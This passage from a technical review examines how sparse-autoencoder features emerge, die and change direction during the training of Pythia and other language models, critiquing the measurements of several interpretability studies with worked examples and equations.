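Carriers appear early partly because of how they are defined. A carrier must be stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, so it has to exist by the third, at step 40,000. A feature that forms at step 80,000 doesn't qualify, even if it lasts until the end.

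Stecher and colleagues also report that a stricter definition makes the early start clearer. The share of carriers present by step 1,000 rises from 73% to 86% if a carrier must be stable in five checkpoints, and to 100% if it must be stable in all six. But a feature that is present at all six checkpoints must be present at the first. The same 37 features are present by step 1,000 under all three definitions, and the share rises only because the stricter definitions exclude carriers that appeared later.

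Those 37 features kept recognisable firing patterns through six independent dictionaries. They are only 1.2% of the 3,198 features alive at step 1,000, which seems to conflict with Ge and colleagues' finding that most emergent features persist. Failed matches could account for much of the difference, because a lineage from step 1,000 to the end needs five successful matches in a row. If every feature survived but each match succeeded 42% of the time, $0.42^5 \approx 1.3\%$ of lineages would be complete. This isn't an estimate of survival, since dictionaries find some features more reliably than others, but it shows that there could be few complete lineages even if very few features disappeared.

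About a third of the carriers (35% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Pythia-410M) are weakly active at step 0, firing on 0.1% to 1% of token positions. Some of these may be initialization features. In Pythia-160M, 29 of the 51 carriers are in layer 2, the earliest layer studied. For one of them, all eight top tokens are the symbol that replaces undecodable text. Even an untrained model would give that token its own vector.

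### Which features die

Narrow features seem to die much more often than broad ones. Stecher and colleagues divided the features alive at step 1,000 into quarters by the entropy of their firing patterns. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest. The figures for Pythia-410M were 38% and 0.4%.

These rates don't match the carrier counts. A quarter of 3,198 features is about 800, and a 43% survival rate would leave roughly 340, but only 37 lineages run from step 1,000 to the end under the stated definition. The rates may use a different set of features or an additional condition for carriers, so the ordering is more reliable than the percentages.

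A separate test gives the same ordering. Stecher and colleagues trained a classifier to predict future carriers in Pythia-160M from six properties measured at step 1,000. Firing entropy was the strongest predictor. The classifier ranked a carrier above a non-carrier 80% of the time, but carriers are so rare that only 4 of its top 37 choices were correct.

Some narrow features may only appear to die, since dictionaries trained with different seeds often differ in which rare, spelling-based features they contain, even when the model hasn't changed. Broad features are also less likely to fall below the minimum firing rate used to count a feature as alive.

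The largest wave of feature deaths occurred in layer 11 of Pythia-160M between steps 80,000 and 120,000. The model's validation loss kept falling throughout, but the effective rank of the layer's activations fell from 84 to 28, and then to 13 by the end of training, while the largest activation value fell from 108 to 15. Most of the remaining variance lay in directions that the readout uses. Stecher and colleagues argue that a dictionary with 32 active features per token can't usefully divide activations that vary fairly evenly in only about 13 dimensions. The 37 or so surviving features fired on every token. The deaths in this layer therefore reflect a change in geometry that the autoencoder couldn't describe, and they don't show that the model lost what it had learned.

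### Learning or the learning-rate schedule?

Training usually begins with a *warmup*, during which the learning rate rises to its peak. Pythia's warmup lasts 1,430 steps, so at step 1,000 the learning rate has reached 70% of its peak. Features might emerge around then because the model has finished learning simple statistics, or because its updates have become large enough to produce them.

Repeating the run with other seeds can't distinguish between these explanations if the schedule stays the same. Van der Wal and colleagues found consistent learning phases across their Pythia runs, the first between steps 1,000 and 10,000, but either explanation could account for that consistency.

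Features in the GPT-2 model also emerge around step 1,000, but each of its steps uses fewer tokens than Pythia's. Michaelov and colleagues, who copied the training setup of this model family, used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, a quarter of Pythia's batch. By step 1,000, GPT-2 would have seen about 0.5 billion tokens and Pythia 2.1 billion. The onset therefore seems to depend more on the number of updates than on the amount of text, but the evidence is weak because it covers only two kinds of model and the onset step is approximate.

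He and colleagues changed the warmup directly, but they studied the readout instead of features in the residual stream. In Pythia, the readout reorganises most between steps 512 and 1,600, a window that includes the end of warmup. They trained models of 31 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, once per condition. One had the normal warmup and another had half of it, 715 steps. The shorter warmup didn't change either of their timing measures. The median readout feature still reached its largest norm at step 64, and the norms still changed most at step 1,024.

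This looks like evidence against the schedule, but the saved checkpoints are mostly powers of two, which may be too far apart to reveal a shift. If warmup lasts $W$ steps and the peak learning rate is $\eta$, the learning rates up to step $t$ add up to about $\eta t^2/(2W)$ during warmup. He and colleagues also trained models whose readout had its own learning-rate multiplier $m$. Suppose an event happens once the readout's total learning rate reaches a fixed amount. Its date is then proportional to

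$$t \propto \sqrt{\frac{W}{m}}$$

for events during warmup. The table compares this simple rule with the results, using the normal run to set the fixed amount for each measure and allowing for the constant learning rate after warmup.

| Run | Median peak, predicted | Median peak, observed | Largest change, predicted | Largest change, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout rate × 0.25 | 128 | 128 | 2,180 | 2,048 |
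| Normal | (64) | 64 | (1,024) | 1,024 |
| Readout rate × 4 | 32 | 32 | 512 | 512 |
| Half warmup | 45 | 64 | 724 | 1,024 |

The rule fits all the runs with a different readout learning rate. For the shorter warmup, it predicts dates about halfway between two checkpoints on a logarithmic scale, so the experiment could easily have missed the shift. Some dates are also uncertain by a checkpoint. In the normal run, for example, the largest change was at step 2,048 in one of the three dictionaries. The shorter warmup did speed up learning, since the validation loss at step 1,024 was 0.52 nats lower than in the normal run.

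He and colleagues trained another model with a warmup of 5,720 steps but left it out of the comparison because training stopped at step 4,769, before the learning rate reached its peak. By the same rule, this warmup, which is four times as long, should double both dates, to steps 128 and 2,048. The run's checkpoints are public, and each shift would be one full checkpoint, so the run could provide clearer evidence about the readout than the halved warmup did.

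## Do abstract features form later than token-level ones?

Existing studies all find that abstract features form later than token-level ones. Part of that result is guaranteed, because an untrained model already gives each token its own vector but has nothing that links "authentication" to "login". Among the features that training creates, more abstract ones also seem to form later, but the tendency is weak.

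### Three patterns and three phases

Xu and colleagues call a feature *token-level* if it fires mainly on one token, such as "century". An abstract feature, which they call *concept-level*, fires on varied tokens that share a meaning. Their examples include a user authentication feature that fires on "authentication" and on the code fragment "getRole()". *Weak concept-level* features are in between and cover a few forms of one word, such as "arrive" and "arrives".

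Xu and colleagues followed features in their warm-started dictionaries for layer 4 of Pythia-410M by looking at the texts that activated each feature most strongly. They describe three patterns. A feature can keep its token (*maintaining*), move from one token to another token or to a concept (*shifting*), or start as noise and become coherent (*grouping*). The table gives their examples, with checkpoint numbers converted to steps.

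| Pattern | Step 0 | Steps 5,000–11,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining | "information" | "information" | "information" |
| Shifting, to a concept | Cataldo, Catalonia, Catalyst | Catalan, Louisa, Louisianans | Luis, Miguel, Fernando |
| Shifting, to another token | "ignorance" | "isFunction", French "graisse" | "Function" in code |
| Grouping, to a concept | "infrastructures", "Kimberling", "Eminem" | "compelling", "uneasy" | "compelling", "credible", "serious" |
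| Grouping, to a token | "MIT", "Notwithstanding", "shrugged" | "shaking", "lmrC" | "BMRP" |

Xu and colleagues sorted a random sample of 256 features into these patterns and divided training into three phases. During *initialization and warmup*, the dictionary contains token-level features and noise. In the *emergent* phase, abstract features form and the noise fades. In the *convergent* phase, both types of feature stabilize.

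The classification scheme assumes part of its conclusion. A feature can start only as token-level or as noise, so the scheme has no category for a feature that is abstract at step 0. Xu and colleagues say that shifting always begins from a token-level feature because no abstract ones exist at initialization. That is plausible, but the scheme can't test it. The examples of shifting are also the least convincing, since the autoencoder may simply have reused the dictionary entry that goes from "Cat" through "Louis" to Spanish first names.

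### Measuring how far a feature has formed

To get beyond reading examples, Xu and colleagues defined a *progress measure*. For each feature, they take the 25 inputs (a token together with its context) that activate it most strongly at the last checkpoint. They then run those same inputs through an earlier checkpoint and compare the model's activations. Twenty-five inputs make $25 \times 24 / 2 = 300$ pairs, so the measure at step $t$ is

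$$M_i(t) = \frac{1}{300} \sum_{j<k} \cos\left(x_j^t, x_k^t\right) - \overline{\cos}_{\text{random}}(t),$$

where $x_j^t$ is the activation for input $j$ and the last term is the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen inputs at the same checkpoint. A feature has formed to the extent that its inputs resemble one another more than random inputs do.

Here is a made-up example with three inputs per feature instead of 25.

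| Inputs | Similarities at step 0 | Average | Similarities at the end | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "information" in three contexts | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 |
| "compelling", "credible", "serious" | 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Random inputs | | 0.1 | | 0.2 |

The feature for "information" scores 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 at step 0 and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 at the end, so by this measure it was there from the start. The abstract feature's score rises from 0 to 0.5.

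In Pythia-410M, token-level features usually have high scores from the beginning, while abstract ones start lower, rise and level off. Weak concept-level features often fall in between. Xu and colleagues found similar results in Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and four other layers of Pythia-410M. The results were mostly similar in two GPT-2 models. The trend also held when they compared the dictionary's feature activations on each input instead of the model's own activations.

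### How much of the early score is built in?

Two inputs with the same token start out similar even in an untrained model. Suppose that such a pair is more similar than a random pair by an amount $s$, and that pairs with different tokens are no more similar than random ones. If token $v$ occurs $n_v$ times among a feature's 25 inputs, then

$$M_i(0) = s \cdot \frac{\sum_v n_v(n_v - 1)/2}{300}.$$

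The score at step 0 then depends only on how often tokens repeat in the list. With $s = 0.6$:

| Top 25 inputs | Same-token pairs | Score at step 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One token, 25 times | 300 | 0.60 |
| Two word forms, 10 and 15 times | 45 + 105 = 150 | 0.30 |
| Five tokens, 5 times each | 50 | 0.10 |
| 25 different tokens | 0 | 0 |

A model that has learned nothing thus shows the same order that Xu and colleagues observed, from token-level through weak concept-level to abstract features. They recognise the problem for weak concept-level features in an appendix, where they use the same split of 10 and 15 and explain that repeated pairings inflate the score. This inflation is largest for token-level features.

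Part of the rise for abstract features also comes from how the inputs are chosen. Xu and colleagues choose inputs that strongly activate one feature at the last checkpoint, so the inputs are likely to be unusually similar there and less similar the earlier the checkpoint. Choosing the top 25 inputs at an early checkpoint and tracking them through later ones would show how much of the rise comes from this choice.

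A fairer baseline for a token-level feature would be random inputs that contain the same token. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a feature for "firm" fires at step 0 on both senses of the word, as in "hold firm" and "oil firm". Between steps 5,000 and 11,000, its top examples still include a firm mattress, but by the end they all concern companies. Measured against random inputs containing "firm", the final top inputs should score about zero at step 0 and higher later. This token-level feature therefore detected the word from the start but became specific to one meaning only after at least 3% of training. Some abstract features may well have formed before that.

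The measure also depends on the baseline, which is the average cosine similarity between random inputs. A cosine can't exceed 1, so if the baseline is 0.98, no feature can score above 0.02. That is why every feature's score briefly dropped to near zero in the GPT-2 model whose activations became almost parallel.

So the progress measure mostly confirms that untrained models distinguish tokens but don't group them by meaning. To learn whether abstractness delays a feature's formation, we have to exclude features already present at step 0.

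### Complexity among the features that training creates

Ge and colleagues sampled 100 emergent features from their crosscoders and had Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, rate the complexity of each from 1 to 5 based on its strongest activations. More complex features tended to reach their largest decoder norm later, with a correlation of $r = 0.309$ ($p = 0.002$).

The square of the correlation is 0.095, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variance in peak times. If both quantities were roughly normally distributed, the more complex of two randomly chosen features would peak later with probability

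$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.309)}{\pi} \approx 0.60,$$

compared with 0.5 if there were no relation. With only 100 features, the 95% confidence interval for $r$ runs from about 0.12 to 0.48. The true link could be stronger than the measured one, because errors in the ratings weaken a correlation. But it would take very noisy ratings to hide a strict order from simple to complex.

The time a feature peaks is also different from the time it starts to form. A feature could start forming at step 1,000, like most emergent features, and keep growing until step 100,000. The correlation could therefore also arise if simple and complex features start forming at the same time but complex ones take longer to mature.

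Ge and colleagues also looked for three well-known types of feature in Pythia-6.9B, using simple rules instead of a language model's judgement. *Previous-token features* respond to the token before the current one. *Induction features* fire when a token occurs for the second time and help predict whatever followed it the first time. *Context-sensitive features* depend on the wider context. Previous-token features appeared at around steps 1,000 to 5,000. The other two types appeared over a much wider range, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

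This order makes sense mechanically. An induction head has to find a place where the preceding token matches the current one, so it needs an earlier head to copy information about each token to the next position. The order also resembles the one in which models learn statistics, first of single words and then of longer sequences.

The timing is harder to explain. In earlier work, induction heads formed near step 1,200, so most of the induction features took at least eight times as many steps to appear as the heads that should drive them. The heads may first implement a general copying rule, with separate features for particular repeated patterns forming only later. Until someone dates the heads and the features in the same model, the order in which they form is better supported than the exact steps.

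The result is about how much context a feature needs, which probably overlaps with how abstract the feature is but isn't the same thing. None of these types represents a concept. An induction feature, for example, can fire on a meaningless string as long as the string repeats.

Inglis had similarly found that simpler features appear early in Pythia-70M's training and more complex ones later. Inglis took this as support for the *distributional simplicity bias*, the hypothesis that networks learn simple statistics of their data before complicated ones.

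### A Japanese-English model

The studies so far all use models trained mainly on English. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) studied llm-jp-3-1.8B, which has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained on 950 billion tokens of English, 592 billion of Japanese and some code. They trained a separate TopK autoencoder on the middle layer for each of six checkpoints, at steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. The text for the autoencoders came from Wikipedia, half in English and half in Japanese.

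They collected up to 50 of the texts that most activate each feature and compared the mix of feature types across checkpoints, without matching individual features. This avoids the problem of losing track of a feature from one checkpoint to the next, but it can't show whether any particular token-level feature turned into an abstract one.

They also sorted all the features automatically by language, counting a feature as English if at least 90% of its texts were English, Japanese if at least 90% were Japanese, and mixed otherwise. Mixed features dominated early, single-language features became more common by the middle checkpoints, and mixed features then increased again.

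The mixed features found early in training are very different from those found late. A feature that fires at random on this text has only about a two-in-a-billion chance of getting 45 or more English texts out of 50, so it would almost always count as mixed. One example from the last checkpoint, a feature for definitions that fires on the relevant phrases in both languages, also counts as mixed. Inaba and colleagues distinguish random features from meaningful ones by reading the examples, and conclude that the model learns meanings within each language before it connects them across languages.

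For granularity, they sorted the first 100 features at each checkpoint by hand into four classes:

- token-level, such as a feature that fires only on "cat"
- synonymy, such as one for "cat" and its Japanese equivalent
- semantic similarity, such as one for "cat" and "dog"
- uninterpretable

Token-level features became more common from early to mid-training, and the two abstract classes became more common from mid to late training. Uninterpretable features declined throughout. "Mid-training" here falls early in the run, since step 10,000 is only 1% of the way through and step 100,000 is 10%.

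The first 100 features are as good as a random sample, but the sample is small. If 30% of the features fall into a class, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, and about 13 points for the difference between two checkpoints. Only large shifts in the mix of classes would be visible.

The increase in token-level features may be compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding of such features at step 0, although the two results seem to conflict. Inaba and colleagues have no checkpoint at step 0, and their step 100 is close to the point at which token features in Pythia temporarily shrink. If activations in the bilingual model also become nearly parallel for a while, an autoencoder would have trouble separating tokens then. Inaba and colleagues also use a stricter definition, which requires a feature to fire consistently on identical tokens, not just mainly on one. A checkpoint at step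 0, labelled by the same rules, would help to separate these explanations.

### Subject domains in Pythia-12B

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, studied much broader features, for nine subjects such as physics, law and history. They fed 26,074 exam questions from the benchmarks MMLU and MMLU-Pro to Pythia-12B and kept the activation at the last token of each. They then trained one small autoencoder on the final checkpoint and applied it to 24 earlier checkpoints. The autoencoder has 512 features, only one of which is active per question.

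A language model labelled each feature from its ten strongest examples, then used the label to predict whether the feature fired on ten more. Sawmya and colleagues kept the features whose predictions scored above 0.9 on F1, which combines precision and recall. With five positive and five negative examples, the predictions must identify all five positives and include at most one false positive. A label that gives the right prediction 80% of the time would pass in about a quarter of cases. The researchers then assigned features to subjects by comparing the labels with the subject names. For example, they assigned "Newton's Laws Applications" to physics and "Natural Phenomena and Processes" to both biology and chemistry.

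| Steps | Change in the share of concepts active |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | Below 3% throughout |
| By 5,000 | Up 19.4 points |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | Up 17.5 points |
| 20,000 to 30,000 | Down 31.8 points |
| 30,000 to 40,000 | Up 55.9 points |
| 143,000 | Above 99% |

Some features for physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy were active from the first steps, while none for history, biology, chemistry or business were active until about step 10,000.

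These dates may reflect the dictionary more than the model. A fixed dictionary from the last checkpoint can fail on earlier ones just because directions have rotated. In the readout, He and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on the final checkpoint fitted it well but reconstructed early checkpoints poorly. The final figure of over 99% is also almost guaranteed, because the dictionary was made for that checkpoint.

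Allowing only one active feature per question can also make features count as inactive even if the model separates the subjects well. If all the activations at a checkpoint share a large common component, that component can determine which feature is active, so the same few features are active for almost every question. A temporary change in the common component could also produce the dip at step 30,000, which seems likelier than the model losing a third of its concepts and relearning them within 20,000 steps. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the dip reflects a reorganisation of features or a period of less effective optimisation.

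The early start for physics and mathematics is also suspicious. Sawmya and colleagues attribute it to the frequency of numerical and formal language in the training text, but the model has seen hardly any of that language after one or two training steps. A simpler explanation is that questions in these subjects often end in digits or symbols, which even an untrained model distinguishes from words.

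They also compared ten model sizes, each at its last checkpoint. Fewer than 5% of the concepts were active in models below 200 million parameters, compared with about 95% in the 410-million-parameter model. Before comparing the models, they rotated each one's activations to match those of the 12B model. They don't describe doing this for the checkpoints, although it would have removed the most obvious objection to that comparison. The jump between sizes may still be partly an artefact of the winner-takes-all rule, and Pythia-160M is hard to rely on because its last layer uses so few dimensions by the end of training.

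A third comparison applied dictionaries from individual layers of Pythia-12B to all the other layers. Features from the earliest layers were mostly inactive in the middle of the model and partly returned near the output. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the first and last layers both represent details of individual tokens.

The choice of layer could affect how many token-level features a study finds. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examined 3.5 million features in five models and found that features for a single vocabulary item concentrate in layer 0. Xu and colleagues' main results come from layer 4 of 24, while Inaba and colleagues used layer 12 of 24. The proportions in the two studies therefore aren't comparable, even at the same stage of training.

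### Judging a feature by its strongest examples

All of these studies except the rule-based searches classify a feature by the texts that activate it most, which can make an abstract feature look token-level. If a feature fires at strength 10 on "Monday" and at strength 6 on the other weekdays, its top 25 examples will probably all be "Monday". If the strengths even out later in training, the feature will seem to have become abstract, although it fired on the same words all along.

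Another weakness is that Xu and colleagues and Inaba and colleagues labelled features by hand, which both groups acknowledge is subjective. Neither group reports hiding which checkpoint each feature came from, so the labellers might have looked harder for concepts in features from late checkpoints.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses a stricter procedure to compare types of autoencoder. The judge sees ten of a feature's strong activations, but not the feature's number, its activation values or the type of autoencoder it came from. A feature counts as a concept only if one idea best explains at least six of the ten and no surface rule, such as an exact token, fixed phrase or named entity, is enough by itself. Under this rubric, some of Xu and colleagues' abstract features, such as the one for Spanish first names, might not qualify. Applying the rubric to features from several checkpoints, in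 random order, would be an easy improvement.

Abstract features may also be present before a dictionary finds them. Both TopK and an L1 penalty drop weak features, so a growing feature becomes visible only once it passes some threshold. Suppose two features grow steadily from step 1,000 to step 21,000, one to a strength of 10 and the other to 2. If the autoencoder detects anything above 1, it finds the stronger feature at step 3,000 and the weaker one at step 11,000. If abstract features are typically weaker or rarer, they'll seem to form later even if they start at the same time as token-level ones. The progress measure avoids this problem because it uses the model's activations directly, but it has the biases already described.

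*Dataset Sensitivity in Feature Matching* notes doubts about whether the single-token features of a randomly initialized model describe the model or mostly the text that researchers feed into it. If they describe the text, we can infer little about learning from the fact that token-level features appear first.

Researchers can also study the order in which features form without relying on human or machine labels. *Crosscoding Through Time*, for instance, ranks grammar features by their causal effect on predictions.

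### Gradual or sudden?

Xu and colleagues conclude from smooth progress curves that most features form gradually. Ge and colleagues measured the time from a feature's first appearance to its peak norm and found both gradual and abrupt cases. In Sawmya and colleagues' data, whole groups of concepts seem to appear between consecutive checkpoints.

Much of this disagreement could come from the measures. The progress measure averages over 300 pairs, so it can rise smoothly even if each input joins the group suddenly. When 5 of the 25 inputs have joined, 10 pairs are similar, and this number grows to 45 with 10 inputs, 105 with 15, and 190 with 20. Xu and colleagues also plot training steps on a logarithmic scale, where steps 1,000 to 10,000 take up as much space as steps 10,000 to 100,000, so a rise that looks gradual may take only 6% of training.

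The winner-takes-all rule has the opposite effect, making steady growth look like a jump. If a history feature's score on history questions rises steadily from 0 to 1 while a competing feature's score stays at 0.5, the history feature is inactive throughout the first half of that period and active throughout the second.

Decoder norms have neither problem, so Ge and colleagues' mixed result is the most believable of the three. But some of their abrupt cases may come from the crosscoder splitting one lasting feature among several dictionary entries. Pythia's checkpoints are also too far apart around step 1,000 to show whether features that form then start suddenly or gradually.

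## Does a feature keep its direction and layer once its meaning has settled?

A feature's direction usually keeps changing long after the texts that activate it have settled. Three studies found this in Pythia, but none checked whether the features moved relative to one another or rotated together with the model's whole activation space. Only relative movement would mean that the model rearranged its features. Features can also move between layers, according to evidence from an image model.

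### Three measurements of drift

Xu and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each feature's decoder direction at every checkpoint in their warm-started chain and its direction at the last one. In Pythia-410M, these similarities are mostly low and widely spread at first, then shift towards 1. A typical feature's similarity stays low or flat, rises quickly, then levels off at a high value. The results look similar in four deeper layers and in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B.

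Part of the rise is guaranteed, because the curve's last point compares the final direction with itself. If a feature turned by 10 degrees between neighbouring dictionaries, in a new random direction each time, its similarity to its final direction would still rise from about $\cos(10°)^{56} \approx 0.42$ to 1 over the chain's 56 steps. The levelling-off is better evidence that the direction settles, since the similarity would keep rising until the end if the feature drifted at a constant rate.

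Xu and colleagues also plotted the paths of individual decoder vectors and marked when each feature's meaning became stable. The vectors kept moving noticeably after that point, though the paper gives no figure for how far. A token-level feature counts as formed from step 0 if its token never changes, so its path includes the large changes of early training. It isn't surprising that the vector for "information" moves while the model is still learning to use the word. Drift in a late-forming abstract feature after its meaning has settled would be more interesting.

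Ge and colleagues projected each emergent feature's decoder vector at one checkpoint onto its vector at another, then averaged over features. Vectors from before step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal to those from after it. The features then turned slowly, and their final directions still clearly resembled those they had soon after step 1,000. The crosscoder started training with the same decoder matrix for every checkpoint. This could only make a feature's directions more alike, so it can't explain the early turn, but it may have added to the later resemblance. The vectors before step 1,000 were short, which is a reason to be cautious about the early turn.

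Stecher and colleagues followed long-lived features, called carriers. At step 1,000, the carriers' firing patterns already resembled their final form, but their directions did not. The change in firing pattern between neighbouring checkpoints (one minus the correlation) was within 5% of its late-training value by step 1,000, while the change in direction kept shrinking throughout the run.

They describe this as function preceding direction. But the matching rule's cut-off caps the measured change in firing at 0.5, and dictionary noise hides small changes. If two dictionaries of an unchanged model gave correlations of 0.8, the measured change could not fall much below 0.2, and firing patterns would seem to have settled once it reached that level.

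A more basic problem with the comparison is that rotating the whole activation space changes every direction but leaves every firing pattern the same. Firing patterns could therefore seem to settle before directions even if the features had also reached their final arrangement relative to each other by step 1,000.

### When the whole space turns

Suppose a layer applies a weight matrix $W$ to an activation $h$. For any rotation $R$,

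$$Wh = (WR^\top)(Rh).$$

If every activation rotates from $h$ to $Rh$, the layer still computes the same result as long as its weights rotate from $W$ to $WR^\top$. Matrices that write to the residual stream have to rotate too.

The weights can't compensate for a stretch in the same way, because transformers normalise the length of an activation before using it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) proves that this rules out free stretching and shearing. The angles between features are therefore meaningful, even though each feature's direction depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

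For example, three features in two dimensions might each turn by 60 degrees between checkpoints A and B because the whole space rotated. They might also turn separately, with the months feature turning in the opposite direction from the other two.

| Feature | Direction at A | Direction at B, whole space turns | Direction at B, features move separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0° | 60° | 60° |
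| Months | 30° | 90° | −30° |
| Commas | 90° | 150° | 150° |

You can distinguish the two versions by the cosines between features, but not by measuring drift, because every feature's cosine similarity with its old direction is 0.5 in both.

| Pair | A | B, whole space turns | B, features move separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays and months | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Weekdays and commas | 0 | 0 | 0 |
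| Months and commas | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Rotating the whole space leaves the overlaps between features unchanged. If the features move separately, the weekday and month features no longer interfere with each other, but the month and comma features now cancel out when both are active.

Training can be expected to move features individually. Separating overlapping features that are often active together reduces interference, and newly formed features need room. A rotation of all features together is harder to explain. The loss is the same for every orientation of the space, so its gradient has no component along a pure rotation. Adam could still produce one, because it scales each weight's update separately, which makes its steps depend on the choice of axes.

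That dependence also limits how freely the space can rotate. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) explains that training gives some coordinate axes special status, partly because of the optimiser. Pythia-160M shows signs of this. In layer 5 at step 40,000, Stecher and colleagues found a coordinate with a value of 624, while the average length of an activation vector was 41. A random rotation would spread such a value over many coordinates.

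### How to test for a common rotation

Fitting a single rotation with the orthogonal Procrustes method can distinguish the two cases. When the whole space turns, undoing the 60-degree rotation brings all three cosine similarities back to 1. When the features move separately, the best single rotation is 30 degrees, and it raises the average similarity only from 0.5 to 0.58.

The map has to be a rotation, because a more flexible one could hide relative movement between features by changing the angles between them. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared rotations with affine maps, which can also stretch and shear, between language models trained separately on different languages. The affine map had a lower average error (0.44 against 0.69), but the rotation was better at retrieving the right counterpart in the other language, which it did 88.7% of the time.

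A rotation can line up fifty random directions in 768 dimensions with fifty others at an average cosine of about 0.98, because the directions within each set are all nearly perpendicular to one another. Fitting a rotation to the carriers and scoring it on the same carriers would therefore prove nothing. One should fit it to the model's activations, or to half of the features, and score it on features not used in the fit. The rotation should also be the same at every layer, because all the layers add to one residual stream.

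Comparing the angles between features at two checkpoints requires no fitting. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs, and one can check whether the pairs that overlap at the end of training already overlapped earlier. Most pairs will be nearly perpendicular at both checkpoints, so the few that overlap provide most of the information.

None of the three drift studies reports either test. McCann's comes closest, using a rotation to make a Pythia-70M dictionary from step 3,000 work much better at step 143,000.

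McCann also reports the rotation's distance from no rotation at all, $\|R - I\|_F = 16.81$, compared with 32 for a random rotation in the model's 512 dimensions. This distance gives the average cosine between a direction and its rotated copy:

$$1 - \frac{\|R - I\|_F^2}{2d} = 1 - \frac{16.81^2}{1024} \approx 0.72.$$

A typical direction turned by about 44 degrees after step 3,000. This fits well with the slow rotation that Ge and colleagues found after step 1,000, and it suggests that much of the later drift they found could be shared, although the two results come from different models and layers.

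McCann's test is also weak evidence about individual features. In a toy model trained on brackets, McCann's dictionaries explained 94–98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A high score can therefore come from a rotation that aligns the activations' overall mean and covariance but not the individual features.

The toy model also gives a reason to doubt that one rotation covers every layer. Between two late checkpoints, the fitted rotation's distance from the identity was 10.4 at the input (an average cosine of about 0.16) but only about 3 at the last layers (about 0.93). If only the axes had changed, the rotation would be the same at every layer. The input distance may be too high, though, because the toy model has too few distinct inputs to determine much of the rotation.

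Some evidence suggests that features in Pythia also moved relative to one another. Ge and colleagues' measure of total feature dimensionality fell and then rose around step 1,000. It depends only on the lengths of the decoder vectors and the angles between them, so rotating all the vectors together can't change it. But the lengths were also changing at the time, as emergent features grew. Scaling every vector to length one before computing the measure would show how much of the dip came from the angles.

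### Putting the old directions back

Stecher and colleagues transplanted the carriers' decoder directions from step 1,000 into the finished model, and the result seems to show that the late changes in direction matter. In another condition, they replaced only the encoder rows, which determine when each feature fires. The table gives the increase in prediction loss in nats.

| Change to the carriers | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
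|---|---|---|
| Remove them | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Use decoder directions from step 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Use encoder rows from step 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

The old directions did slightly more damage than removal. In Pythia-160M the difference could easily be noise, since the 95% interval for removal runs from 0.51 to 1.26. In Pythia-410M that interval is 0.48 to 0.56, so the difference is more likely to be real.

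Simple geometry predicts this result for almost any unrelated direction. Suppose a feature is active at strength $z$, and its old and new directions have length one and a cosine similarity of $c$. Removing the feature leaves an error with squared length $z^2$. Using the old direction $d'$ instead of the new direction $d$ leaves

$$\|z d - z d'\|^2 = 2z^2(1 - c),$$

which is larger than $z^2$ whenever $c$ is below 0.5. With $c$ near zero, the squared error doubles, because the model loses the right vector and also gains a wrong one.

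The transplant therefore confirms that the finished model can't use the carriers' old directions, but not that the features were badly arranged at step 1,000. A rotation of the whole space would make the old directions fail just as badly, even if every angle between features stayed the same. Stecher and colleagues conclude that later calibration of the decoder directions accounts for most of the carriers' importance, but the experiment can't distinguish calibration from such a rotation.

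The encoder swap has the same problem. An encoder row is also a direction in activation space, so an old row will measure activations incorrectly once their direction has changed. If a feature stops firing as a result, the effect is the same as removing it. The effects of the two swaps also can't be shares of a single total, because in Pythia-160M they add up to 1.54 nats, far more than the effect of removing the features.

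A better experiment would be to fit a rotation between the two checkpoints' activations, apply it to the old directions, and transplant the rotated directions. If the loss recovered, the features would have kept their arrangement; otherwise, they would probably have moved relative to one another. Random unit vectors would be a useful control.

Two details further limit what the transplant can show about ordinary features. Some carriers didn't exist yet at step 1,000, and the paper doesn't explain which early directions it used in their place. The carriers that matter most for the loss are also the hardest to interpret. In Pythia-160M, removing the 19 carriers with low-confidence labels raised the loss by 0.91 nats, while removing the other 32 raised it by only 0.001. Many of those 19 fire on undecodable symbols or fragments of text. The experiment provides little evidence about features with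 clear meanings, such as causes or legal phrases.

He and colleagues made the opposite swap at the model's output, applying the final readout to an early hidden state. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 scored "is" higher than "are". When they applied the final readout to the same hidden state, "are" scored higher. This hints that some directions near the output keep their orientation, because the final readout should have been useless on such an early state if the last layer had rotated completely since step 1,000. With only two possible answers, though, the result could be luck.

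### Movement between layers

Järve and colleagues studied how training changes the layer where a feature is easiest to detect. They trained ViT-Tiny, a 12-layer vision transformer, for 300 epochs (passes through the training images). One model learned from ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 image classes, and another from Mixed 10, a smaller dataset with broader classes. They looked only at the CLS token, an extra token that collects information about the whole image.

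Each feature comes from a dictionary trained at one reference epoch and layer. For every other epoch and layer, the feature's similarity score is the higher of two rank correlations. One comes from applying the reference dictionary unchanged, and the other comes from the best match in a dictionary trained at that epoch and layer. This gives each feature a grid of scores $S_{\ell,t}$ by layer $\ell$ and epoch $t$.

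To find the feature's position, they discard scores of at most half its highest score outside the reference point, then take a weighted average of the remaining layers:

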